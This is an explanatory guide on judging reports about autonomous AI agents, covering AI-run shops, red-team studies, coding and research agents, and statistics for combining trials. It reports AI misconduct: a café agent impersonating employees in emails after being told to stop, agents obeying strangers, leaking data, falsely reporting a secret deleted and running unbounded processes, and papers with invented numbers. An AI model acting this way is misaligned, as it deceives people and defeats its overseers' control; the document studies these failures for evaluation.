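Retelling can even turn news coverage into an official-looking record. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. According to the summary, no direct harm has occurred, but the explanation below it attributes violations of labour rights to the agent. Anyone counting incidents in such a database should trace each entry to its source to avoid counting one story several times.

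In June a reporter visited the café for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). A screen on the wall showed that a stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 since 15 March, a loss of 93.8%. The stake is larger than the AP's $21,000, and neither report explains the difference. Most of the menu was unavailable. The telephone for speaking to the agent didn't work, so the barista relayed the reporter's questions.

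By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to compare them. The barista recalled that the agent had been relaxed under Gemini, but now it checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns, even though the agent hadn't stocked any for that day.

Most of the money had gone while the café was still using Gemini, so GPT-5.5 shouldn't be blamed for the 93.8% loss. Comparing results before and after the switch isn't fair either, because the café had setup costs and curious crowds under Gemini, but trained staff and hardly any cash when GPT-5.5 took over. To compare the models, Andon Labs would have needed two similar cafés or several switches between the models.

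In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. The table shows that the successive accounts have little in common.

| When, in 2026 | Reported by | Figures | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks after opening | PYMNTS | 44,000 kronor, or $4,659 | Revenue |
| 11 May | Brooks | Over $5,700 in sales, and under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 | Revenue and cash |
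| June | Nextgov/FCW | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | Cash |
| 12 November | Tuutti | Fewer than ten purchases on most days, and token costs that often match or exceed the day's revenue | Customers and one kind of cost |

Even at $10 per purchase, ten purchases bring in only $100 a day, less than a third of the average in the first two weeks. The drop is consistent with people coming out of curiosity and not returning. But the limited menu, the cold weather and the café's sign may also have contributed. Business Today (2026) mentions a visitor who walked past the entrance twice.

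The token costs are less serious than they sound, because a $100 bill on a day with $100 in sales would still be less than a human manager's pay. By November, the café's main problem was its lack of customers.

The pessimistic headline proved more accurate, although the May figures behind it were weak evidence. The café was still unprofitable about seven months after opening. With so little cash left in June, it presumably stayed open because Andon Labs kept paying. These accounts are good evidence that the agent failed to make this café profitable, but much weaker evidence of why it failed or how an agent would do in a busier location.

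### The San Francisco store

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 10 April and put an agent named Luna in charge. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes the setup in more detail than most stories do. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 and a debit card. The founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. In its first weeks, the agent ordered far too many candles and muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

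The New York Times put the loss since opening at $13,000. That same month, Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quoted co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that the agent "is making a profit". Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the agent had spent about $13,000. Backlund may have meant that recent sales exceeded the cost of the goods sold, and the $13,000 may have included wages and opening stock, but readers can't confirm this without the store's accounts.

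Five months later, a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the resulting article at length. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, the agent answered that it didn't sell lollipops. Screens displayed every sale to the dollar and a balance that had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of the AI tokens.

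Few developers publish their sales so openly, but the balance is still hard to interpret. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. One clerk for the 56 hours a week advertised on Andon Market's website, at the lowest wage in the New York Times article ($22 an hour), adds about $27,000. Since sales didn't cover the tokens, rent and wages alone should have reduced the balance by about $65,000, but it fell by only $40,000. Somebody else was probably paying some of the bills, in which case the shop was losing more than the screens showed.

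The shop's lead employee told the reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that the backers would cover rent and operations for three years, which fits this explanation. A reader who relied on Axios' description of Andon Labs as an "arm" of Anthropic would mistake the shop for Anthropic's own trial. Andon Labs is a separate company that has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

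Visitors also couldn't see how much the agent decided by itself. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post published in the agent's name, says the agent made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. The SFGATE reporter thought people had to approve everything. A clerk told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with the agent providing a checklist. Full logs of human and AI decisions would show who was right, but the blog post, which responds to a request for them, offers only a few examples.

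Reporters may also change the behavior they observe. During the Axios visit, the agent detected from a conversation that a journalist was present and put an enthusiastic note on its screen. A customer in the shop at the time had tried and failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie. Such uneventful successes for an agent seldom make headlines, though one customer's brief attempt is a far easier test than the one the Wall Street Journal's reporters set.

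Coverage can also bring in customers. The shop's website advertised its appearances in the New York Times and on NBC News. The agent acknowledged in its post that some people came out of curiosity about AI, and that this wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. Sales in the weeks after a big story therefore partly reflect how many people saw the story.

### Who benefits from the coverage

Andon Labs built the agents, chose the sites, set the budgets and switched the café's model, so both shops are trials run by the agent's own developer. Andon Labs is an outside tester only in relation to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because it doesn't make their models. A reporter's visit doesn't make the trials independent, but it gives readers some facts that Andon Labs might not have volunteered, such as the dead telephone and the empty shop.

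The company also gains from attention. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* describes the company's main customers as AI labs that want to know how well their models work autonomously. In a job advertisement on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company calls its vending machine at Anthropic "a huge hit" and says one of its papers got almost a million views.

A company that sells tests can benefit as much from an entertaining failure as from a success, so readers shouldn't assume that Andon Labs exaggerates how well its agents do. Its incentives may be changing, though. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, which gives the company more to gain from agents that work.

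### Are these trials stunts?

Local journalist Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, calls the San Francisco shop a marketing tool and admits that writing about it helps the company promote itself. Andon Labs told Blooloop that the shop was a "controlled experiment" and not a business opportunity. The shop is controlled in the sense that staff are protected, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, but it lacks a scientific control because there is no similar shop with a human manager.

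The best defence is that real businesses expose failures that planned tests miss. Andon Labs says its purpose is to find safety problems before they cause widespread harm. To get a quick answer from the city's alcohol licensing department, the café's agent signed an email with the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a person. After its supervisors told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. A vending machine simulation does not include a licensing department for the agent to deceive, and a test designer would have had to anticipate this behaviour to test for it.

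Lessons from real shops can improve planned tests. The second version of Vending-Bench draws on Andon Labs' real deployments and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. Simulated trials can then measure how often a failure seen in a real shop happens.

This defence justifies running the trials, but it doesn't require the publicity. Andon Labs could record the same failures in a shop that nobody wrote about, with customers who came for coffee rather than to talk to an AI. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, makes a different objection, that suppliers and the police lose time to an experiment they never agreed to join. A trial can be partly a publicity stunt and still reveal something important, so readers should judge the reported failure separately from the reason for reporting it.

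### Details to extract from a story

A reader should look for six details before using a press story as evidence. The table lists these details for Andon Labs' two sites where the coverage includes them.

| Detail | Stockholm café | San Francisco store |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 by June | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April |
| Duration | About seven months by November, after a month of preparation | Five months by the September visit |
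| Number of users | No total; fewer than ten purchases on most days in November | No total; almost no customers during two press visits |
| Who set it up | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| What was counted | Revenue, cash, purchases or token costs, depending on the story | Sales and a balance that probably leaves out some costs |
| What a human shop would have done | No comparison | No comparison |

Readers can sometimes roughly compare the agent with a human owner themselves. Rent and one clerk cost the San Francisco shop about $420 a day, the full price of fifteen of its $28 mugs. Many human owners would lose money on those terms. But most would have put price tags on the goods, whereas the founders left them off so that customers had to ask the agent.

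The comparison can also make a dramatic story look ordinary. In August 2026 the San Francisco agent dismissed an employee, and news outlets ran headlines saying that an AI had fired its first human. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, so a human manager might well have acted sooner. It is more revealing that the agent forgot the attendance policy it had written and somebody had to remind it. Other failures are clear without a comparison shop. In its first week of buying stock, the Stockholm agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

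## Weighing an academic or institutional test

Universities, research companies and government institutes usually publish more about their tests than newspapers do, including the tasks, the settings and the number of failures. When one of these tests contradicts a developer, people tend to say that the developer's result "failed to replicate". They use the phrase for three different kinds of test:

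- A **rerun** puts the same system through the same tasks. If the result is about the same, the developer probably reported it correctly and wasn't just lucky. If it is much worse, the original figure was wrong, lucky or dependent on some detail that the developer left out. A rerun can't show whether the tasks resemble anyone's real work.
- A **new-task test** gives the same system different work. A good result shows that the ability extends beyond the developer's examples. A bad result limits the claim, but the original figure may still be correct.
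- A **similar-system test** changes the model, the scaffold or the agent's permissions. It can show that a weakness is widespread, but it can't confirm or refute what a developer reported about its own product.

Reruns are uncommon, because developers often keep their tasks private and replace old versions. Two of the three outside tests described below gave a developer's system new tasks, and the third set up a system in a way its makers advise against.

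### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to tools, memory and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat platform Discord and a human owner. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

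The study presents eleven main cases, almost all of them failures. Agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then disclosed the whole email that contained it. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. Agents also accepted false identities, started background processes with no stopping point, and sent a fabricated accusation to a whole mailing list.

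Five more cases describe attacks that failed. Agents rejected more than 14 variations of disguised instructions, refused to forge the sender of an email, and wouldn't alter stored messages. Two agents recognised an impostor's email, though they checked it by asking the account that the email described as stolen. Even among the eleven main cases, one is largely about two agents helping each other download a file.

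The eleven cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the attempts. They could come from 20 attempts, a rate of 55%, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.55%. Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate a rate and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. The participants were also persistent. Several failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and when an agent refused planted instructions, the attacker reworded them until it complied. Readers can't use the cases to rank the models either. Ash, an agent running Kimi K2.5, appears in many of the worst incidents, but participants may have approached it more often.

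According to *The Premise*, an unsigned web page, OpenClaw's maintainers have three objections to the study by Shapira and colleagues. The objections are that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, not a bot for a crowded chat server, that the study didn't compare it with similar products, and that the researchers connected it to Moltbook, a social network for agents that the maintainers consider insecure. The page is secondhand and partisan, but the first objection matches what Shapira and colleagues wrote about their own setup. It didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly, and it loosened some default restrictions. The study therefore can't show how safe OpenClaw is when people use it as intended.

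Some owners do set up OpenClaw carelessly. MITRE (2026), an American research nonprofit, reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet, with saved passwords and keys within reach. Without the total number of installations, we can't tell how common the mistake is. The lack of a comparison with other products matters to someone choosing between them, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that these failures can happen. The Moltbook objection is even weaker, because most of the documented failures came through Discord or email.

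*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a later study, ran a fixed set of attacks on several agents of this type, so it could report success rates. On average, more than 60% of the attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, as did more than half of those on one scaffold designed for better security and more than 20% of those on Claude Code. The attacks came from the study's own automated attacker, so the rates apply to a prepared opponent and not to ordinary use.

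### Sakana's AI Scientist

In 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to take a research project from idea to finished paper for about $15. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) write in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that the most enthusiastic reviewers relied on the company's own information and hadn't run the system. The three researchers installed it and gave it the new task of making a film recommendation algorithm use less energy.

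The system proposed ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more. It classified all twelve as new, although several were well known. Coding errors kept five of the twelve experiments from running. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to try four values of a setting but used the same value throughout, which invalidated the result.

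The test supported one of Sakana's claims, its estimate of $15 per paper. The seven papers cost $42 in model use, or $6 each, so Beel and colleagues considered $15 realistic for more complex work. But they also worked 25 hours, not counting installation, which is much more than "autonomous" suggests. They needed this time mostly because the system required starting code in a special format.

Beel and colleagues used one small dataset, one code template and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a third-year bachelor's student did the setup and coding. They ran only twelve experiments, so the true failure rate for similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

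The developers have since published their own results in *Nature*. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that can work without a code template. The developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so if three typical human papers had been submitted, there would have been about a 22% chance that at most one scored high enough. People had also selected the most promising ideas and papers. The result shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would.

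The *Nature* paper lists wrong implementations, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the system's common faults, much as Beel and colleagues had. The two studies' results differ on the system's built-in reviewer. In the outside test, it rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although a conference had accepted five of the ten. In the developers' test, which covered hundreds of papers, it was about as accurate as human reviewers and too lenient, accepting roughly half of the papers that the conference had rejected. The tests may have used different versions of the system, but ten papers were too few to explain the difference in any case.

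A third test shows how outsiders' choices can affect a result. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran both versions of the AI Scientist and two other systems on 15 research proposals, and had three language models grade the papers from 1 to 5. These systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.87, while a competitor called FARS averaged between 2.14 and 2.47. But FARS had written the proposals. Each version of the AI Scientist also wrote three papers per proposal, which a language model merged into one, so the graders never saw the originals. Two of the graders agreed closely, but this doesn't show that human scientists would agree with them.

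### A month with Devin

The startup Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the real programming problems in the benchmark SWE-bench and published a video of Devin completing a paid freelance job.

The research company Answer.AI then tried Devin on 20 tasks from its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. Devin copied data from one office program to another without trouble, but it spent over a day on a task that proved impossible. One engineer worked with it for several hours on a new feature, gave up, and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. The team couldn't tell in advance which tasks Devin would complete.

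Three successes in 20 is 15%, almost the same as Cognition's benchmark score. Answer.AI's test was consistent with the company's figure, but not with the impression people got from the video. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different and, with only 20 of them, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, specialised programming tools that Answer.AI uses, so a company with more common tools might have had better results.

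An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, found much the same. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one complete success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. The agreement between two teams with different code is more convincing than either result alone. Yet the engineer kept the subscription. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) explains that the engineer had learned to split up large tasks and to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work. Both trials measured what newcomers got from the tool, and they left out some useful partial work by counting only finished tasks.

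Later studies looked at how often software projects accepted Devin's pull requests, or proposed code changes. METR's study of AI-written changes found that acceptance by maintainers is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% between December 2024 and July 2025. Devin was the only one of five agents to improve steadily. But its rate over the last 11 weeks was 68%, so 80% may be a generous estimate from noisy data. Projects accepted 46% of Devin's bug fixes, compared with 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex.

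*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) started from the same public dataset but estimates a much lower chance of acceptance for Devin, 43% after adjusting for differences between projects, which is the lowest of the five agents. It covers only Python projects and runs to November 2025. Pinna and colleagues included other languages, but only pull requests that somebody had reviewed or commented on. Neither rate is comparable with Answer.AI's 15%, because users may abandon bad attempts before proposing a change.

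Devin has changed a great deal since those studies. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) described in November a version that can oversee software projects for days or weeks. Cognition (2026) reported in December that accepted pull requests per day had risen 95% since September and that annualised revenue had passed $1.4 billion. These figures are good evidence that customers find Devin useful, but not of its success rate, since accepted pull requests can double because twice as many people use the product. Answer.AI tested an earlier version, so its result shouldn't decide whether anyone buys Devin today.

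### Delays, small budgets and other weaknesses

Academic results often appear after the developer has replaced the system.

| Study | Latest evidence in it | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | Model version from May 2024 | February 2025 | About 9 months |
| Pinna and colleagues | Code changes up to July 2025 | February 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Code changes up to November 2025 | July 2026 | About 8 months |
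| Lu and colleagues | Manuscript submitted in July 2025 | March 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Shapira and colleagues | Trial in February 2026 | February 2026 | Less than a month |

Developers who publish in journals face the same delay, as the *Nature* paper shows. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week. At that pace, a result would be 23 points out of date after 30 weeks, though the rise seems to have levelled off. An old result can still help identify particular faults, and a reader can then ask whether the developer has shown that they are gone.

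Small budgets limit the number of tasks and the choice of model. The outside tests of the AI Scientist and Devin cost $42 and $212 in usage fees, and each covered about a dozen tasks. Outsiders may also lack the skill to get the best from a system. For example, Princeton's first test of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench gave it less than half its later score. A report on elicitation should at least state how long the testers had used the product, whether they asked the developer for help, and what they tried after the first failures.

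Universities also depend on developers for access. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) tested only models that its researchers had permission to attack, and acknowledges that this narrowed the selection. If the companies with the weakest models are least likely to give permission, published studies will make the field look safer than it is.

Researchers also have a career incentive to report surprising results, whether dramatic failures or impressive successes, because these attract more attention than a finding that an agent works about as well as its maker says. Many people will see a title like *Agents of Chaos* without reading the study's statement that the system tested was at an early stage and that the aim was not to criticise an unfinished product.

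### Open methods and logs

The main advantage of these studies is that readers can often find the weaknesses for themselves. Answer.AI published a table of all 20 tasks, so readers can see that many failures involved the same few tools. Beel and colleagues listed their test's limits and released their code and a ready-made software environment so that others could repeat the experiments.

Readers can also use logs to correct mistakes in retellings, including those that make a test look much worse than it was. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that two agents in the Discord trial kept a conversation going for at least nine days. The study's web version, which links to the raw messages, says the agents stopped by themselves after about an hour.

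Final results are a poor substitute for logs when the agent writes the report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source AI scientist systems for faults such as choosing a favourable result after the fact. They detected these faults far more effectively with the logs and code than with the finished paper alone. Someone who checks a developer's claim by reading a few polished outputs may therefore miss the same problems the developer missed.

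### Government tests before release

Government institutes can avoid the delay, because developers sometimes let them test a model before the public can use it. They may also have staff who specialise in dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and larger budgets than a university group. The UK AI Security Institute's largest hacking tests, for example, would be expensive for most academics to repeat.

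In 2026, most universities couldn't test Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had withheld it from general release. The institute had access, and its results supported Anthropic's claim about exploiting vulnerabilities but didn't show how the model would do against well-defended systems.

The developer may change the model or add safeguards after a pre-release test, so the report should identify the version tested and explain how it differs from the released product. An institute may keep some details secret for security reasons, which makes its work harder to check than a university's. The institute also usually needs the developer's cooperation, and its government may want domestic AI companies to look capable or safe. Agreement between a developer and an institute is most convincing when the institute wrote its own tasks and published its result without needing the developer's approval.

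### When a replication succeeds or fails

For a rerun, the testers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example 10 percentage points. Let p₁ be the developer's success rate in n₁ runs and p₂ the outsiders' rate in n₂ runs. The difference between the true rates probably lies within this range (with about 95% confidence):

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

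The replication has succeeded if the whole range lies between −10 and +10 points, and failed if the whole range lies outside those limits. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the testers need more runs.

Suppose a developer reports 80% success in 200 runs. If outside testers get 55% in 200 runs, the range for the gap is about 16 to 34 points, so the replication has failed. If they get 70% in only 20 runs, the range is about −11 to 31 points, so the result is inconclusive. The formula assumes that runs are independent, so testers learn less from many repeats of a few tasks than the number of runs suggests.

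Other tests need different criteria:

- Before trying new tasks, outsiders should reproduce at least one of the developer's published results. If they can't, their own setup may be at fault.
- A new-task test counts against a claim only if the tasks fall within it. Sakana had promised to automate the entire research process, so a small machine-learning project was a fair test.
- One failed run isn't enough to refute a claim that an agent can do something. That takes many failures, with good elicitation.
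- A similar-system test can't make a replication fail, however badly the system does. *Agents of Chaos* is evidence about badly configured agents, so it should change how owners set up OpenClaw more than what they believe about its normal use.

The verdict should also cover only one claim and one version. For the 2024 version of the AI Scientist, the claim about cost held up, but not the claim that it needed little human help. Neither verdict applies to the version in the *Nature* paper until someone outside the company has run that version as its developers intended.

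## Combining conflicting reports and designing a shared trial

A reader with two conflicting reports often has to make a decision before anyone reruns either trial. Suppose an online furniture shop is considering an agent that handles refunds. The developer reports 12 failures in 600 dealings with cooperative customers (2%). Outside testers report 30 failures in 100 dealings with hostile customers (30%).

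Averaging the two rates and pooling the counts both give bad estimates of the shop's overall failure rate. The average is 16%, which would be right only if half the shop's dealings were hostile. Pooling gives 42 failures in 700 dealings, or 6%, which would be right only if one dealing in seven were hostile. That share comes from the mix the testers happened to run, not from the shop's customers.

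### From two reports to one estimate

The shop should start by writing down the deployment it has in mind: the version of the agent, its tools and permissions, the customers, and what counts as a failure. In this example, the agent would handle 10,000 customer interactions a month. A failure means giving a refund that breaks the shop's rules or refusing one that they allow.

Next, the shop should remove differences that come from the grading or the system. Logs often make regrading possible. If 12 of the outsiders' 30 failures were only rude replies, for example, their failure rate by the shop's definition would be 18%. A difference in the system is harder to correct. If the outsiders tested an older version, their result can't be converted into one for the new version, so the shop should leave it out or ask them to repeat some of the attacks on the new version. We assume for now that both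 testers ran the same version and that all 30 failures count.

The shop then weights each group's failure rate by its expected share of dealings, using the user-mix formula. If 5% of dealings are hostile, the estimate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%.

Both rates come from samples, so the estimate needs a range. Twelve failures in 600 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.1% to 3.5%, and 30 in 100 with about 22% to 40%. Let h be the hostile share, p₁ and n₁ the failure rate and number of dealings for cooperative users, and p₂ and n₂ the same for hostile ones. The 95% range is roughly

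estimate ± 1.96 × √[(1 − h)² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + h² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The last step is to vary the doubtful inputs, above all the hostile share.

| Hostile share of dealings | Estimated failure rate | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.28% | 1.2% to 3.4% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.2% to 4.6% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 5.6% to 9.6% |

The share of dealings that are hostile matters more here than sampling error. Each additional percentage point of hostile dealings adds 0.28 points to the failure rate. If the shop can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, it can use the agent as long as hostile dealings stay below about 11%. It only needs to know whether the share is likely to be above or below that limit.

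The shop can get a rough idea of the share of hostile conversations from its own records. If staff read 500 past conversations and judge 25 of them hostile, the share is probably between 3.4% and 7.3%, which narrows the estimate to between 3.0% and 4.0% before sampling error. But more people may try to trick the agent once they know it is a machine, so the shop should count again after the first month.

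More testing would narrow the range only modestly, and the most useful kind of test depends on the hostile share. With a hostile share of 5%, another 600 cooperative dealings would narrow the range from 1.2 to 0.9 points on either side, while another 600 hostile ones would narrow it only to 1.1. The hostile rate is the less certain of the two, but it has very little weight in the total. With a hostile share of 20%, adding hostile dealings would narrow the range more than adding cooperative ones.

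Some customers are careless and give the wrong order number or forget what they bought. Suppose they account for 15% of dealings, cooperative customers for 80% and hostile ones for 5%. Neither trial included careless customers. If they make the agent fail as rarely as cooperative customers do, the overall failure rate is still 3.4%. If they make it fail as often as hostile ones do, the rate is 7.6%. That difference is too large to leave to a guess, so the shop should run a small trial with careless users before it buys anything.

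### Dealings that aren't independent

These ranges count each dealing as independent evidence, but dealings within one deployment are rarely independent. The same person may try the same trick ten times, customers may tell each other about prices, as they did in the newsroom shop, and a fault in the instructions affects every dealing.

A standard correction divides the number of dealings by a factor that grows with the size of each cluster:

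effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of dealings per person and r is the correlation between the results of one person's dealings. If r is 0, the dealings are independent, and if r is 1, all of a person's dealings together give no more information than one. Suppose ten people each produced ten of the outsiders' 100 hostile dealings, and r is 0.3. The effective number of dealings is then 100/3.7, or about 27, and the range for the hostile failure rate widens from 22–40% to about 16–49%.

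The same problem arises for whole deployments. If all 600 of the developer's dealings took place in one shop, they are good evidence of how that shop will continue to do, but close to a single observation of how a different shop would do. A buyer would find 100 dealings in each of six shops much more useful.

A report of no failures needs a different calculation, because the usual formula gives a range of zero width. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent dealings is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a record of no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 dealings without a failure, the limit is 0.5%, which could mean 50 failures a month at 10,000 dealings a month. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 dealings, a tester would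 need about 30,000 dealings without one. If the dealings are clustered, n should be the effective number of independent dealings.

### How bad the failures are

A failure rate counts a mistaken $20 refund the same as a stolen customer list. Suppose the average failure costs the shop $20 with a cooperative customer and $300 with a hostile one, who will ask for as much as possible. With a hostile share of 5%, the shop would expect 190 cooperative failures a month, costing $3,800, and 150 hostile ones, costing $45,000. Hostile customers would cause 44% of the failures and 92% of the losses. Halving the cooperative failure rate would improve the results in the developer's next report, but it would save the shop only $1,900 of the $48,800 it loses each month.

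Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency and severity of rule violations separately, then combine them in a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Rabanser and colleagues set severity at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with serious ones in 1% would both score 0.99, so a reader needs the violation rate and severity as well as the score. The scale also treats a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, but the shop could lose thousands of times as much from it. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

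Testers may never see the worst failures. If nobody obtained the customer list in 100 hostile dealings, the true rate could still be 3% by the rule of three, or 15 leaks a month at this shop. Ruling out leaks by testing alone would take thousands of attacks, and attackers would keep inventing new ones. Denying the agent access to the list would take less work.

### A trial that separates the causes

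The 3.4% estimate assumed that both testers ran the same system. Suppose the shop now learns that they used the same model, but the developer's setup checked every refund against the order database and the outsiders' setup had no such check. Either the missing check or the hostile users could explain the gap between 2% and 30%. The shop can't tell which from the two reports, because nobody tested hostile users with the check or cooperative users without it.

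A shared trial would test all four combinations. These are invented results:

| | Cooperative users | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's setup (with the check) | 2% | 8% |
| Outsiders' setup (without the check) | 4% | 30% |

Starting from the developer's result, removing the check adds 2 points and bringing in hostile users adds 6. If the effects simply added up, the two changes together would produce a rate of 10%. The actual rate is 30%, so the remaining 20 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction:

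interaction = 30% − 8% − 4% + 2% = 20 points

Multiplying the effects doesn't explain the result either. Removing the check doubles the rate and hostile users quadruple it, which together would give 16%. The likely reason is that cooperative customers seldom ask for refunds they aren't owed, so the check blocks little unless users are hostile.

How much of the gap is due to the users therefore depends on the setup. Changing the users raises the failure rate by 6 percentage points in the developer's setup and by 26 in the outsiders'. With some evidence on each side, the developer could blame the missing check and the outsiders could blame the agent's weak resistance to pressure.

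The table also corrects the earlier estimate of 3.4%, which applies to neither setup because it combined the cooperative rate from one system with the hostile rate from another. If 5% of dealings are hostile, the shop can expect a failure rate of 2.3% with the check and 5.3% without it.

To get a table like this, the testers should recruit everybody from the same pool and assign them at random to a setup and a role. Half would shop normally, and the other half would earn a bonus for every improper refund they obtained. The testers wouldn't tell participants which setup they had, and each participant would use only one, since people learn from their first attempt. Role-players aren't the same as real customers or thieves, so the trial would explain the gap better than it would predict the shop's losses.

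With 200 dealings in each cell, or 800 in total, the interaction of 20 points would have a range of about 12 to 28 points. With 50 in each cell, the range would be 4 to 36 points.

The testers should spread those 200 dealings over several fresh copies of the agent. Suppose they run five copies per cell with 40 dealings each, and the copies that face hostile users without the check fail 4, 6, 5, 7 and 38 times. The total is 60 failures in 200, or 30%, but four copies failed about 14% of the time and one failed 95% of the time. Testers with a single copy would probably have reported about 14% or, if unlucky, 95%. The variation between copies also shows that the range of 12 to 28 points is too narrow for this agent.

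### What the testers should agree on beforehand

Both sides should write down the definition of a failure, the number of runs and the rule for excluding broken ones before the trial starts, because plans tend to change under pressure. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* gives the example of a test planned for ten runs shortly before a model launch. Three runs turn out to be invalid, everyone else is ready to launch, and the company reports the results over five. The essay proposes that a third party run a standard method for every model, which would prevent such changes. But it also concedes that developers may train models to work well with particular tools or in a particular scaffold. Crossing two setups avoids having to choose one for everybody.

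From the first day, both sides should also hold complete copies of the logs so that either can regrade the results. Graders shouldn't know which setup produced the dealings they grade.

The tester's right to publish needs precise wording. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether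 the findings depended on it.

This is much better than silent editing because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. An agent trial should require less secrecy. A developer may have good reason to withhold its prompts or details of an unfixed security flaw, but the number of failures, the number of dealings and the grading rule would rarely help a competitor. The agreement should prevent the developer from removing those three.

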